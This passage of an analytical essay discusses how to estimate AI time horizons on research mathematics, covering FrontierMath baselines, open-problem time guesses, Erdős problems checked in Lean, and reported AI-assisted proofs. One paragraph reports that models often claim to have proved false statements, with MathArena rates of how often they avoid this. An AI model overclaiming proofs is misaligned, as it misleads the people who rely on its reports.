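Errors on that scale hide progress. If a third of the answers in the key were wrong, a perfect system would score only 67%. The fixed-slope method would put its horizon at 2.2 times the typical problem length, and no better model could get a longer one. Scores from before June 2026 are therefore a poor basis for estimating a trend in horizons.

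The time estimates also rest on little data. The best human data come from a 2025 competition in which Epoch AI gave about 40 strong undergraduates and subject experts four and a half hours to work on 23 FrontierMath problems. They worked in eight teams with internet access but no AI. The average team solved 19% of the problems, and 35% were solved by at least one team. OpenAI's o4-mini solved 22%.

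Forty people working for four and a half hours put in 180 hours and produced about 35 correct answers, which gives a rough success-adjusted time of five hours per answer. But the teams could choose which problems to spend their time on, so this mostly reflects the easier ones. Fifteen of the 23 problems went unsolved by every team and have no finite success-adjusted time. No team had experts in all four of the advanced subjects, and errors in the uncorrected problems may have lowered the human scores as well.

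Models are less likely to have seen questions taken from new research papers in training. MathArena draws such questions from recent abstracts every month for its ArXivMath test. GPT-5.5 scored 74% on the questions from early 2026, and Claude Opus 5 scored 91% on the 49 questions from June. Nobody has estimated how long these questions would take a person. The months a mathematician spent on the paper would be an overestimate, because they include choosing the question, proving other results and writing everything up.

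Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) argues that tests need to drop at least one of four familiar features: being text-only, easy to grade, short enough for experts to finish in hours, and solvable by expert humans. Benchmarks of unsolved problems lack the last two.

### Estimating human time for unsolved problems

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath: Open Problems* began in January 2026 with 14 problems that mathematicians had tried and failed to solve. One is to find a polynomial of degree 23 with a particular symmetry group. Mathematicians believe such a polynomial exists but have never found one. A program can quickly check any proposed answer.

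The mathematicians who contributed the problems also guessed how long the person best suited to a problem would need, working full time, to have a 50% chance of solving it. Their answers were one to four weeks for the easiest problem and three to ten years for the hardest, a range of about 40 to 20,000 working hours. That is about nine doublings, far more than any contest covers.

METR's success-adjusted time is an expected time, rather than the time that gives a 50% chance of a solution. If the chance of a solution were the same in every week of work, the expected time would be the 50% time divided by ln 2, or about 1.44 times as long, so a guess of ten years would become about 14. The choice of reference solver matters far more, since the best-suited mathematician may be many times faster than a typical specialist.

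The contributors warned that their guesses might be no better than noise. Some problems may have no solution in the required form, though Epoch AI aimed for at least an 80% chance that each problem has one. Epoch AI removes a problem once someone solves it, because later models could look up the answer. The collection can therefore show that AI has solved a problem of a certain difficulty, but it does not provide scores for comparing models.

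Estimating a time horizon requires data on failures as well as successes. In August 2026, OpenAI announced solutions to ten long-standing problems and said each cost less than $2,000, but Willison (2026) noted that it did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without success. Ten successes in ten attempts would give a very different horizon from ten in a thousand. Epoch AI likewise argues for using a fixed list of problems, so that the total number is known.

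*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tests AI systems on 68 open problems that Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, chose from a public list of questions posed by Paul Erdős. Each system works alone with a budget of $300 per problem and must prove or disprove the statement in Lean. The formal check matters because models often claim to have proved false statements. When MathArena asked models to prove such statements, GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof 72% of the time and Gemini 3.1 Pro only 16%.

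GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 Erdős problems, or 3%. A score this low gives no better an estimate of the horizon than a score near 100%. With β = 0.6, it implies a horizon of about a sixtieth of the typical human time, which is 35 hours if a typical problem would take a specialist one working year and 350 hours if it would take ten. The same model's Tier 4 score implies 1,100 hours. The two tests have different budgets and ask for different kinds of answer, but the main problem is that Tier 4 is too easy for the model and the Erdős problems are too hard.

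### The Riemann hypothesis and human guidance

Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude in November 2026. The hypothesis concerns the distribution of prime numbers and had been open since 1859. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the day after its release in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*.

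The problem has no measured human time, because no person had solved it. Dividing by a success rate of zero gives no answer. Past failures can still give a lower bound if each year of work had the same chance of success. Suppose mathematicians had spent N person-years on the problem. If the expected time to a solution were T, the chance that all this work would fail is

$$e^{-N/T}$$

This falls to 5% when T is about a third of N. A thousand person-years of failure would therefore suggest an expected time of more than about 330 person-years. But nobody has a reliable count of the effort, and the chance of success was not constant. A mathematician in 2026 could use more than a century of results that did not exist in 1859, so the human time depends on when the work started.

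Researchers cannot now measure how long a person would take to solve the problem either. Anyone who tries it can read the proof, and understanding a proof takes a different amount of time from finding one. Human times for research problems therefore have to come from estimates made before the problems are solved, as in Open Problems.

Even with a reliable human time, one proof is not enough to estimate a time horizon, because a single success does not show how many similar problems the model would fail to solve. The budget also matters. In *OpenAI's secret model settles a $1M math problem*, Mink (2026) reports OpenAI's announcement that an internal model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, using 10,000 AI agents for 88 hours. This is equivalent to one agent working continuously for about a century. By comparison, the budget per Erdős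 problem was $300. The announcement led to a dispute with two mathematicians who had spent a year on the same approach.

According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge guided the approach to the proof until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The time humans would need for the whole problem would therefore measure what Alpöge and Claude could do together. Claude's share might have been a shorter problem, because choosing a promising approach can save years of searching, or it might have been most of the work, and the finished proof doesn't show which.

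Epoch AI listed this difficulty before any of its open problems were solved. It said a solution would be stronger evidence of AI ability if the system contributed more of the ideas, rather than working out examples for a person to generalize. It also warned about solutions that rely on a little-known earlier result or a huge conventional computer search. In both cases, the problem would have needed less new mathematics than expected from the estimated time a person would take to solve it.

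Contest horizons avoid this problem because the model gets only the question. To make a comparable estimate for research, researchers would also have to give the model only the question, fix human times in advance, and count every attempt. They could then measure the value of guidance by giving the same system the same problems with and without an expert's suggested approach.
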